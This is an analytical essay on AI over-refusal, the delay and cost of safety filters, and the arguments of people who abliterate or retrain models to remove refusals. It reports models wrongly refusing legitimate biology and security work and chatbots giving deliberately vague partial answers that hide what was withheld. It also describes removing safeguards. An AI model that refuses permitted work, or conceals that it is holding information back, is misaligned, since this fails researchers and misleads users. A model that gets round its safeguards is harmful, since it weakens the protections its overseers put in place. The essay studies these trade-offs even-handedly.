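Biologists are among the people most affected by refusals. Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 research tasks in protein design and made three versions of each. In one task, the user asks for help designing a protein that binds tightly to another protein. The target is an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the riskiest version. The rest of the request is much the same, so differences in refusal should come from the target.

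In May 2026 they put each request to 19 models five times. They also tested 15 requests whose stated aim was to make something more harmful. The table shows the share of requests that some of the models declined or deflected.

| Model | Harmless target | Riskiest target | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
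| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Six of the 19 models refused about a third or more of the harmless requests, while the other 13 refused 6% or fewer. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has good judgement, since Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 rarely refused harmless requests because they rarely refused anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused few harmless requests but nearly all the openly harmful ones, so a model can refuse someone who states a harmful aim without turning away most biologists.

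These two models respond differently to requests about the riskiest targets, and it is not obvious which response is right. Weidener and colleagues count a refusal of these requests as correct when they score the models. But the requests describe legitimate research, and someone developing a treatment for a toxin's effects would see the refusal as another mistake.

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the harmless requests and the later Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, although Opus 4.5 already refused every request in the riskiest group. When the target was harmless, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. If a researcher uses a model to run a chain of tasks automatically, one refusal may make the whole chain fail.

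Nearly all the Anthropic refusals cited safety policy in a similar way. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from part of Anthropic's service, such as a filter, rather than from the model's reasoning about each request.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a smaller test in which models screened genetic or protein sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to process 37 of the 100 harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. These refusals obstructed a safety check, because a model can't screen a sequence it refuses to process.

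### Deliberate over-refusal

Some wrong refusals are deliberate rather than a failure of training. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon and that waiting for a more accurate filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In a post about its security filters, Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks on purpose a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

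This is a reasonable argument if the worst outcome is bad enough. A filter that misses one request in 1,000 may be acceptable for insults but not for weapons. The easiest way to miss fewer is to block more, which mostly harms legitimate users.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but experiences varied widely. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one independent tester saw the safeguards trigger on about 8% of tasks in a general set, while another saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

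When the filter triggers, a weaker Claude model answers instead. In the decision rule, the loss from each wrong refusal is therefore only the difference in value between the two models' answers. This difference may be close to zero for an everyday health question, but it may be the whole value of the answer for a researcher who chose Fable 5 because the weaker model couldn't do the job.

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and reported that it triggered about 85% less often. The change mainly helps doctors, nurses and people with questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework. It helps biology researchers least, although they have the most to gain from getting round the filter. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

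### Security

Security professionals have a similar problem, but there are fewer figures on it. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in a program's source code but not in its compiled form, the version that a computer runs. Attackers often have only the compiled form, while defenders usually have the source code as well. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. It also says that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive work than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5.

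Individual complaints show how crude a filter can look to the people it blocks. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a programmer who said that the filter triggered in a session where he had typed only "hello!". Another complaint was that the model refused to help edit a security specialist's résumé. People report the strangest cases, so these are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. The mistakes may still discredit the safeguards as a whole, as unworkable password rules did in Adams and Sasse's study.

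### How people react to different refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the way a chatbot refuses makes a difference. They had 480 people in the United States each judge eight exchanges with a chatbot. The questions sounded neutral, and participants received a motive for asking each one. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, or as someone looking for jokes to use against particular groups.

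The chatbot responded in one of five ways:

- It refused flatly, for instance with "I can't answer that."
- It refused and gave a reason.
- It declined but offered related information or a safer topic.
- It partially complied, giving general information without specifics.
- It fully complied.

Zheng and colleagues took flat refusal, refusal with a reason, and redirection from earlier work by Wester and colleagues, and added partial compliance.

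Participants then rated the exchange on scales from 1 to 7 for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and whether they would use the chatbot again. Flat refusal got the worst ratings. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusal did. Explanation and redirection fell in between, with explanation doing slightly better. This fits earlier research, which Dai and colleagues summarise as showing that users prefer refusals with reasons and alternatives.

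The assigned motive made almost no difference on average. The biggest factor was whether the response matched the participant's expectations about how much the chatbot should share. But participants rated that match themselves, immediately after the exchange, so someone who disliked a response probably gave it low marks on everything, including the match.

The choice of questions, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, may also explain part of the result. A complete refusal to explain vaccines would irritate almost anyone, whatever their supposed motive. Partial compliance looks good by comparison because general information nearly answers such a question in full. A nurse who needs a particular dose or a programmer who needs working code would miss the specifics much more, so partial compliance probably has less of an advantage for the professionals who meet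 the most refusals.

Participants were also only pretending to have these motives, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether they stayed in their roles. Someone pretending to be an identity thief loses nothing when a chatbot refuses, whereas a real thief loses the proceeds and a real novelist may lose an afternoon's work. Motive could matter much more when users have something at stake.

Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious. If anything, they reacted more negatively to correct refusals under a malicious motive than to mistaken refusals under an innocent one. Annoyance is therefore not a sign that a refusal was a mistake, and a developer maximising only satisfaction would stop refusing altogether. Satisfaction ratings can help a developer choose between two equally safe responses, but not decide what the model should refuse.

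### Partial compliance and honesty

In this experiment, partial compliance hid that the chatbot was withholding something, an effect Zheng and colleagues call an illusion of compliance. They define partial compliance as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they told the model that wrote the responses not to mention any limits.

A serious objection to designing chatbots to comply partially is that users may not realise anything was left out. If a chatbot gives a vague answer about a drug interaction without saying that it omitted the details, the user may conclude that there are no important details. After an open refusal, the same user would know to ask a pharmacist. Participants did not seem to penalise the concealment. They even rated partial compliance as more transparent than flat refusal, presumably because they couldn't see that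 anything was missing.

A more honest response would include the same general information and a note that the specifics are left out, as in OpenAI's example of the terrorist pamphlet. Zheng and colleagues did not test this combination. Their redirection was open about declining, but offered something related instead of part of the answer. Their results therefore don't show how much of partial compliance's success came from the information it gave and how much from hiding the refusal. If most of it came from the information, an open version would do nearly as well.

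Zheng and colleagues also found that nine models from 2024 and 2025 seldom used partial compliance, possibly in part because the programs that score responses during training often ranked it last. Models have since come to use something similar in biology. Weidener and colleagues classified 15.8% of all responses in their May 2026 test as partial compliance, but they defined it as leaving out important parts with explicit caveats, which is much closer to an honest partial answer. Because of these responses, refusal rates alone understate how often researchers fail to get a complete answer.

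Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions on helping to develop advanced AI models, and users could not see when these took effect. The company had disclosed the restrictions in its system card, but few users read such documents. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters for biology and security frustrating but defensible, and the hidden restrictions damaging. Many AI researchers objected, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. The company then made the restrictions visible and apologised, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

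One argument for concealing refusals is that a visible refusal helps an attacker. Anthropic tests its safeguards with an automated attacker that learns when a request has failed and then tries another approach. An attacker who received a vague answer instead might not realise that the safeguard had worked. But a model can label an answer as incomplete without revealing what triggered the safeguard. Experts are also the most likely to notice when an answer is missing something, which gives them reason to doubt the model's other answers, including the complete ones.

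### From annoyance to removal

None of these measurements shows that over-refusal makes people remove safeguards. Zheng and colleagues' most relevant question was whether participants would keep using the chatbot, and a person who says no may switch to another one. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, the two thirds who pushed back after a refusal may include people whose requests were rightly refused.

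A better test would compare open-weight models. If wrong refusals lead people to remove safeguards, models that refuse more harmless requests should have more uncensored versions. To allow for popularity, the test would measure the share of each model's adapted versions that are uncensored. The models would also have to be similar in size, age and how hard they are to alter.

The biology figures allow a crude version of this comparison, and they don't support the idea. Llama 3.3 refused none of the harmless protein-design requests and Qwen3 Next refused 2.6%, yet Llama and Qwen are among the families that people alter most often. This is weak evidence, because few people who alter a Llama model want to design proteins, these two models are larger than most that people run at home, and the same models may refuse more often on subjects such as sex. Still, it suggests that popularity could easily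 hide any effect of over-refusal.

Even a careful comparison would be hard to interpret because, as OR-Bench found, models that refuse more harmless requests also tend to refuse more harmful ones. The people making uncensored versions of a strict model might be frustrated novelists, fraudsters or both. The researcher would need pairs of models that refuse harmful requests equally often but refuse harmless ones at different rates. In the decision rule, this means varying f while g stays the same.

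After Anthropic's August update, wrong refusals in biology fell sharply within a short time. A company that keeps records of attempted jailbreaks of closed models could check whether attempts in biology also fell relative to those in security over the same weeks. If they fell mainly among people with everyday health questions, that would be good evidence that over-refusal had motivated their attempts.

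## What safeguards cost in delay, money and performance

Safeguards can burden even people whose requests are never refused. Filters take time and computing power, and safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. In the decision rule, t is the delay or fee. It applies to every request, while wrong refusals count only when they happen. Developers who build applications feel these burdens most directly, because they pay for the computing and often choose the filters.

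Users who want to save time or money have a reason to remove a filter or an approval prompt, but not to abliterate a model. A trained refusal needs no extra program and is usually shorter than an answer, so removing it hardly makes the model faster or cheaper to run.

### How filters cause delay

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, runs one filter check before the model starts and another on its answer. Each check is another model call, and the user normally can't see the answer until the filter has approved it.

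The delay from filtering is most noticeable with streaming, in which an application shows an answer while the model is still writing it so that people can start reading earlier. A filter often can't judge a sentence from its first few words, so it has to wait for more. Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that the company's service, by default, holds text back until the filter has checked it and then releases it in chunks, so the user sees pauses and bursts instead of a steady flow.

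Customers can choose an asynchronous filter instead, which checks the text while the user is reading it. This removes the delay, but harmful text can appear before the filter catches it. Microsoft guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the violation, and the application then has to delete text the user may already have read. Microsoft suggests this mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries.

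Microsoft's *Performance and latency* says that turning filters off to improve performance "might be worth exploring" for some lower-risk uses. It gives no figure for the delay the filters cause.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering* (2024), any customer could choose how severe content had to be before the filter blocked it, but only approved customers could disable the filter. Microsoft still required approval in December 2025. Under the 2024 rules, a request also went through unfiltered if the filter was down or couldn't finish in time, so Microsoft itself sometimes put a timely answer ahead of a safety check.

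### How much filters cost

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's original filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23% to the computing needed and refused 0.38% of real requests. It acknowledges that both problems limited the filters' practical use.

The system that uses less computation begins with a probe, a very small classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses signals the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier for a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

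Most of the saving comes from using the larger classifier less. An intermediate design sent every exchange to a smaller classifier, which costs about a third as much to run, and sent about 10% of exchanges on to the larger one. If checking everything with the larger classifier costs 1, this design costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The new system costs about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much as the intermediate design.

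Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system's overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the previous generation added 23% to the cost of running the model, the new system adds about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because they compared the new system with their own later version of the old filters, whose overhead may have been different. That version refused only 0.073% of real requests, so the new design probably accounts for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. These figures also come from a developer assessing its own product.

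People who run open-weight models have to supply their own computing power. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion parameters. The Llama 4 models it protects use 17 billion for each token, so the filter needs about 70% as much computation per token. It adds much less than 70% to the response time, because it mostly processes existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. But someone who runs an 8-billion-parameter model at home would need a filter larger than the model, unless they found a smaller one.

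### A worked example

In this invented example, a model takes 0.5 seconds to start and 0.02 seconds to write each token, so a 300-token answer takes 6.5 seconds. A filter checks and releases the text in chunks of 50 tokens. Each check takes 0.1 seconds, and the model keeps writing during the checks.

| Setting | First words appear | Answer finishes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
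| Filter holds back each chunk | 1.7 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Filter checks the answer in parallel | 0.6 seconds | 6.6 seconds |

Over 1,000 requests, the standard filter adds 200 seconds, or about 3%, to the total time. But it more than triples the wait for the first words, so users could easily notice it.

Suppose a model costs $10 per 1,000 requests, and a filter, either a small classifier or a large general-purpose model, runs two checks per request. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which compares ways of sorting refusals by type, puts the cost of 1,000 classifications at about $0.005 with a small classifier and $10 with GPT-4o. Sorting refusals isn't safety filtering and the prices are two years old, but they give an idea of the range.

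| Filter | Added cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Small classifier | $0.01 |
| Anthropic's newer system, at 0.8% | $0.08 |
| Anthropic's first system, at 23% | $2.30 |
| Large general-purpose model | $20 |

Depending on how well a filter is chosen, it can therefore cost almost nothing or twice as much as the model it checks. A hobbyist who sends 1,000 requests has little reason to care about $2.30, but a company that handles 100 million a month would pay $230,000 a month for the same filter. The newer system would cost that company about $8,000 a month, which is probably less than the expected cost of one serious scandal.

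### The safety tax

Researchers use "safety tax" for the performance a model loses when a developer trains it to be safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The definition in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) is more useful because it allows for a tax of zero:

tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after safety training)

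For example, if a model solves 80% of reasoning problems before safety training and 74% afterwards, the tax is 6 percentage points. If its score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, seem especially prone to losing performance through safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to reason improved its reasoning but made it less safe, and that subsequent safety training restored the safety but reduced the reasoning ability. Of the two sets of safety data tested, the one that made the model safer also reduced its performance more, according to the survey.

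How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training appears to depend on the developer's method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. Another method leaves the parameters that matter most for reasoning unchanged during safety training. So a loss measured in one model isn't evidence that every safe model has lost as much.

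The safety tax is also a weak reason to remove refusals, because there is no reason to expect abliteration to restore mathematical ability that the model lost in safety training. A user who wanted that ability back would need a version from before that training, and developers seldom release one that can follow instructions.

### Whether altered models answer better

Abliteration can even make a model worse. Arditi and colleagues found little damage, but *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) mentions more recent reports of lower general ability, which further training can partly repair. The paper links only to a Reddit post for this, which isn't strong evidence by itself. The paper's own experiment gives better evidence, although it was designed to answer a different question.

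Yoon and colleagues tested whether safety training reduces helpfulness more in some languages than in others. They compared four open models with abliterated versions of the same models, using 300 harmless but alarming-sounding requests in each of six languages. GPT-5 mini judged which version's answer was more helpful, comparing each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers defined the "safety cost" as the abliterated version's win rate, and concluded that it was generally higher in languages other than English.

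The table gives the rates for four of the languages, from a subset of requests to three of the models.

| Language | Win rate of the abliterated version |
|---|---|
| English | 31.6% |
| Chinese | 35.8% |
| Thai | 41.2% |
| Korean | 44.3% |

Two equally helpful versions would each score about 50%. The judge therefore preferred the original models on average in all four languages, even though researchers had chosen the requests to provoke mistaken refusals. This doesn't fit the idea that removing safeguards generally improves answers. Abliteration may have damaged the models, or safety training may also have made their answers clearer or more accurate. Either way, someone who abliterates one of these models to get better answers to such requests would usually be disappointed, though perhaps less often in Korean than in English.

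Some losses don't show in the averages. On the requests most likely to provoke refusals, differences in refusal rates explained most of the variation between languages in how much performance was lost to safety training. On the other requests, the two versions refused at similar rates, but their answers still differed in quality. When both versions answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how complete and usable the information was. A user may get a less complete answer from a safety-trained model without seeing a refusal. That is harder to notice than a refusal, so it is less likely to make anyone remove a safeguard.

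Qwen3 is an exception to the language pattern. Its performance loss was highest in English, at 57.4%, compared with 44.1% to 55.6% in the other languages that Yoon and colleagues compare. They attribute this to safety training that works poorly outside English, so it neither protects users of other languages nor reduces the quality of their answers.

They then trained two small Qwen3 models, one with English safety data and one without, to check the result without using abliteration. The model without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English but 41.6% on average in four other languages. This supports their explanation for Qwen3. It doesn't confirm that safeguards in other models reduce performance more for non-English users, because the difference here ran in the opposite direction. If the main finding is right, non-English users should have somewhat more reason to want altered models,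 but the study didn't measure whether they use them more.

### Dropped safety instructions

The clearest case of a developer dropping a safeguard because it made a model worse is Meta's removal of Llama 2's default system prompt. The prompt, released with the model in July 2023, told it to be helpful but avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content, among other things. People soon found that the model refused ordinary requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asked where to buy a can of coke and got a warning about illegal drugs.

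With the default prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the rates fell to 14% and 15.6%. Meta had reported a false refusal rate of 0.05%. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a critical commentary on the release, called that figure clearly false. Meta's rate and XSTest's rates may measure different things, since researchers wrote XSTest's harmless requests to provoke mistaken refusals.

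Meta (2023) updated its guidance on 11 August, less than four weeks after the release. Meta's *Llama 2* attributes the change to users' complaints about false refusals, which can result from "overly broad instructions to be cautious". Meta recommended removing the prompt as the default but kept it as an example for people who wanted to experiment. It also told developers to keep using classifiers to catch unsafe output. Röttger and colleagues say that Meta acted in response to an early version of their paper and to other criticism.

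Meta gave over-refusal as its reason. It didn't mention that a long system prompt takes time and computation to process with every request.

Dropping the prompt left the model's trained refusals in place. Dropping it matters more in an abliterated copy, where Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt still prevented much of the harmful output.

In *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template* on Hugging Face, clayp proposed removing the safety message from the instructions that came with a redistributed Llama 2 model. Anyone who copied the new instructions would run the model without the message, perhaps without knowing it had existed.

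Mistral's first instruction-following model complied with even the most unsafe requests in XSTest. After Röttger and colleagues told the company, it described the model as intentionally unmoderated and offered an optional safety prompt. The prompt reduced unsafe answers but raised the share of harmless requests that the model fully refused from 0.8% to 9.6%. Developers had to decide whether the extra safety was worth the additional refusals.

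By the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta was recommending a system prompt for the opposite purpose, to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The prompt tells the model never to lecture people about being nicer and not to refuse political requests. But Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* says that developers should also add external protections such as Llama Guard. Meta has therefore moved some of the safeguarding from the prompt to a filter, which may make fewer mistakes but costs more to run. A developer who uses the new prompt without a filter gets a more permissive model.

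### Whether people remove safeguards for these reasons

To show that delay makes people remove filters, researchers have to find people who removed one for that reason. Measurements of the delay, expense or performance loss a safeguard causes aren't evidence of why people remove it.

The best evidence of this kind comes from developers' forums. 中秋 陆 (2023), in *problem with streaming chat api*, complained that Azure's version of a chatbot model produced its answers in blocks, while OpenAI's version streamed them properly. Another user said Azure's content filter might be to blame and suggested applying to disable it. Six people marked the reply as helpful, though that doesn't show any of them applied.

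Later discussions mostly recommend the asynchronous filter instead. A reply in *In GPT4 streamed responses all chunks come in a single batch* says this filter stops the batching, and a reply in *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk* points to the same option. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a page in the documentation for the AI SDK programming toolkit, says some users fixed slow streaming this way. This is good evidence that delay leads some developers to relax a safeguard. It also suggests that many would accept a filter that didn't slow the stream, since they chose one over having no filter.

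Some users ask to disable a filter for reasons other than speed. Elhanafy (2025) was building an agent that needed to recognise messages about self-harm and respond to them. The agent behaved unreliably even with the self-harm filter at its lowest setting, so Elhanafy asked how to handle or disable the filter. A faster filter wouldn't have helped, because the filter was obstructing another safeguard.

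Forum posts can't show how common either motive is, because developers whose filters work have little reason to post. Customers must apply to Microsoft to turn filters off, so the company presumably has a better record of their reasons. It could check whether fewer applications mentioned delay after it introduced the asynchronous filter. That change would be more informative than the reasons alone, because applicants might give whichever reason they expect Microsoft to approve.

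The evidence that people remove safeguards to save money is weaker. The Reddit users and criminals who ran local models to save money were avoiding the fees of a commercial service, not the cost of a filter.

Cost may matter more when people decide whether to add a filter than when they decide whether to remove one. Open-weight models generally don't come with a separate filter already running, so a developer has to find one, install it and pay for the computing. Many may never do so, because of the cost or because the application works without it. This leaves their applications unprotected, but a survey that asked why developers removed their filters would miss these developers, because they had no filter to remove.

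## The arguments of people who remove safeguards on principle

Some people would remove safeguards even if they caused no delay and never blocked a legitimate request. They object to somebody else deciding what a model on their own computer may say. Eric Hartford's essay *Uncensored Models* is an early statement of this view. He published it in May 2023, after retraining several open-weight models to seldom refuse requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automated abliteration in late 2025, defended similar views to NPR three years after Hartford's essay.

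Between them they make four arguments, about ownership, cultural differences, power and tools. A person can accept one and reject the rest. Hartford also complains that safeguards obstruct novelists, but that is over-refusal, which a more accurate safeguard would fix.

### Ownership

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes, comparing a model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. His premises are that owners may decide what their property does, and that a model on someone's computer is property like any other. If both are true, the owner may remove the model's refusals.

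The argument from ownership applies only to models that people run on their own computers. Hartford accepts that a public chatbot should resist dangerous questions. The argument doesn't support people who jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude, because other people own the computers those models run on and could equally say that their machines should do what they want.

Ownership doesn't normally include a right to harm others. Someone who runs an image model at home has no right to make sexual pictures of a classmate, who never agreed to them and gains nothing from the owner's freedom.

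Hartford could reply that this is an objection to what some people do with a model. A novelist who alters a model and writes a murder scene with it has harmed nobody. The law can punish the people who do cause harm, which is the reasoning most of us accept for kitchen knives.

Ownership is a good defence for altering a model for one's own use, but not for publishing the result. A man who takes the guard off his own saw mainly risks his own fingers, but owning the workshop doesn't justify handing out unguarded saws to strangers. Hartford published his models and Weidmann published his tool, so both also need an argument about what other people should be able to have.

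### Cultural differences

Hartford argues that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model", including Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He denies that there is one correct set of values for a model, and says that even if there were, nobody has shown that it would be OpenAI's.

Hartford objected to how developers trained many open models in 2023. They used answers from ChatGPT, refusals included, so the models learned to refuse much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI's decisions therefore affected other developers' models, and Hartford believed these models also picked up a liberal and progressive bias. A commenter on *Public-facing censorship is safety theater*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that tens or even hundreds of millions of people distrust technology companies' restrictions for this reason. Weidmann told NPR that letting a few companies decide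 what models refuse creates "a stifling intellectual climate".

The argument assumes that people can reasonably disagree about what a model should say, and that no company has the authority to decide for everyone. Hartford adds the practical claim that people should start from a model without limits so that each group can add its own. He calls this "composable alignment".

Cultures differ over erotic fiction, blasphemy and abortion, but hardly any want a model that helps people poison a water supply. Respect for cultural differences is therefore a reason to loosen restrictions on fiction and political opinion, but not on weapons. Most removal methods remove both kinds of restriction.

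Hartford would reply that each group can put the restrictions on weapons back. But no group has to, and the people who most need restricting won't. A group also doesn't always have to start with a model that has no safeguards. OpenAI already separates defaults that users can change from rules that they can't, and it could let users change more defaults without loosening the rules.

The people who make uncensored models also impose their own judgements. Hartford removed both refusals and answers he considered biased from his retraining data. One reader asked in the comments how he had identified the bias, and whether he was just giving the model a different one. A few accounts also receive most of the downloads of uncensored models. Still, a user who dislikes one producer's choices can go back to the original model and alter it differently, which ChatGPT's users can't do.

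### Power

Weidmann mainly worries that the powerful will have unrestricted models and everyone else won't. He told NPR that this "will lock in power structures forever". He is working to keep his tool available in case sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

In June 2026 the founder of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, made a related complaint after certain leading models suddenly became harder to get. According to a copy of his announcement in aloknnikhil's forum thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, he said advanced AI should belong to all of humanity and not be a privilege that a few can revoke.

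Weidmann's argument requires three things to be true:

- Powerful organisations can use models with fewer restrictions than the public gets.
- This gives them a lasting advantage.
- Removing refusals from open models would reduce that advantage.

Some evidence supports the first. Microsoft, for example, lets only approved customers turn off its filters. The other two are more doubtful, partly because they treat two kinds of access as one. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, published an open letter in favour of open-weight models. According to *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026), Huang argued that start-ups and universities could build on such models without training their own or paying the highest prices. They could do nearly all of that with a model that still refuses to help with a weapon.

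Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, either. NPR, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, reported that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. With a gap that small, "forever" seems too strong. But even if every open model answered every question, the large companies would keep their lead and the computing power to run far more copies of their models.

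A more serious objection is that removing refusals could strengthen small-time criminals against their victims while leaving governments as powerful as before. Governments and large companies employ specialists, so a refusal hardly slows them down. A would-be criminal who can't program gains much more from a model that will write malicious code.

Anthropic tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would refuse dangerous requests with and without its safeguards. On three benchmarks, the original scored about 90%, according to Wright. An abliterated version scored 3%, 2% and 12%, and Anthropic found no significant loss of ability. The company expects both governments and other groups to cause real harm with such models. The benchmarks measure whether a model refuses, not whether a beginner could use its answers to carry out an attack. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and Wright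 argues that fears about open models have at least as much to do with commercial rivalry as with safety.

Weidmann's supporters can reply that unskilled people include victims and dissidents as well as criminals, and that a government or company with too much power could do more damage than any number of petty fraudsters. Whether they are right depends on how much damage one person can do. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every million people with an unrestricted model would try to use it for mass killing. The expected number of attempts is 0.001 if 1,000 approved people have access, and ten if ten million do. A society can tolerate ten more scammers in exchange for a fairer distribution of power, but ten attempts to release a pathogen could do far more harm. The argument from power is therefore much more persuasive for political speech and routine security work than for biological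 weapons.

### Tools and responsibility

Weidmann compares a model to a search engine and calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". Hartford ends his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter.

Some people who remove safeguards on principle argue that a tool has no aims of its own, so the blame for a crime belongs to the person who chose to commit it. Even if that is right, blame only deters people who expect to be identified. When a model runs on a private computer, its developer has no record of who asked for what. Comparing models to cars is awkward for this argument, because cars have number plates and drivers need licences, largely so that the police can trace them.

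However, the police catch people who commit crimes with knives, even though knives have no number plates. Investigators usually start from the crime, and a fraud gives them a victim, messages and a payment to examine, whichever model wrote the script. This argument holds for many ordinary offences, but it fails where the offender is abroad and out of reach, doesn't expect to survive the attack, or causes harm that no later punishment could repair.

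The guilt of a user who misuses a model doesn't automatically clear everyone else. We can blame both a burglar and the locksmith who taught him, if the locksmith had good reason to expect the burglary. A producer who publishes a general-purpose model knows much less about any particular user than that locksmith knew about the burglar, but does know that some users will be criminals.

Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, raises a problem with comparing abliterated models to search engines. He told NPR that some of these models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other company. A search engine may return the same information, but without the praise. Hunter was describing what he had seen in use, so his account doesn't show how often this happens or whether it changes what people do.

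The comparison is also little help when a user is a danger to himself, because telling a suicidal person that he is responsible for his own choices is unlikely to protect him. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded Hartford's work, and 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* described the result in its headline as AI "that will tell you how to kill yourself".

Hartford has at least published the opposing case. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he asked OpenAI's model to explain why he was wrong, and its first point was the risk of misuse. He concluded that his own argument was stronger "and, of course, correct", though he granted that both sides had some validity.

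### The altered DeepSeek model

Many people who dislike uncensored models make an exception for a version of DeepSeek's R1 that was retrained by Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight reasoning model, and it avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Perplexity published its retrained version, and its *R1 1776* says the purpose was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship.

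Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to detect questions about them in several languages. The system gave them 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored responses, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. They then trained R1 on factual answers to such questions. People and language models judged whether the model's answers were evasive or sanitised, using over 1,000 examples. The company reports that the model reasoned as well as before.

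eWeek gives an example involving Taiwan and Nvidia. The original model declined to make a financial prediction and restated China's claim to Taiwan. The altered one analysed the risks to the company, including Chinese tariffs and cyberattacks.

All four arguments for removing safeguards work well here, and the objections to them are weak. An investor who learns how a crisis might affect Nvidia's share price harms nobody, and the answer would not help a criminal. The restriction protected a government from unwelcome discussion, and people who worry about concentrated power ought to oppose that.

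But Perplexity also had to supply new answers, because the original model sometimes stated the Chinese government's position instead of refusing, and suppressing refusals wouldn't have changed that. Perplexity says good answers were hard to find, and according to The Decoder, it hasn't disclosed exactly where they came from. This makes it difficult to check its description of the new model as "unbiased". An American company's account of Chinese politics is probably more accurate on Tiananmen Square than the Chinese government's, but it is still an account the company chose.

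### What separates the cases

The fact that a state imposed DeepSeek's restriction does not explain why removing it seems justified. States also ban images of child abuse, and few people want a model without that limit. And if a company trained its model to avoid discussing the company's own scandals, removing that restriction would seem as justified as removing DeepSeek's.

Truth doesn't separate the cases either. Perplexity replaced evasions with facts, but correct instructions for making a nerve agent are facts too.

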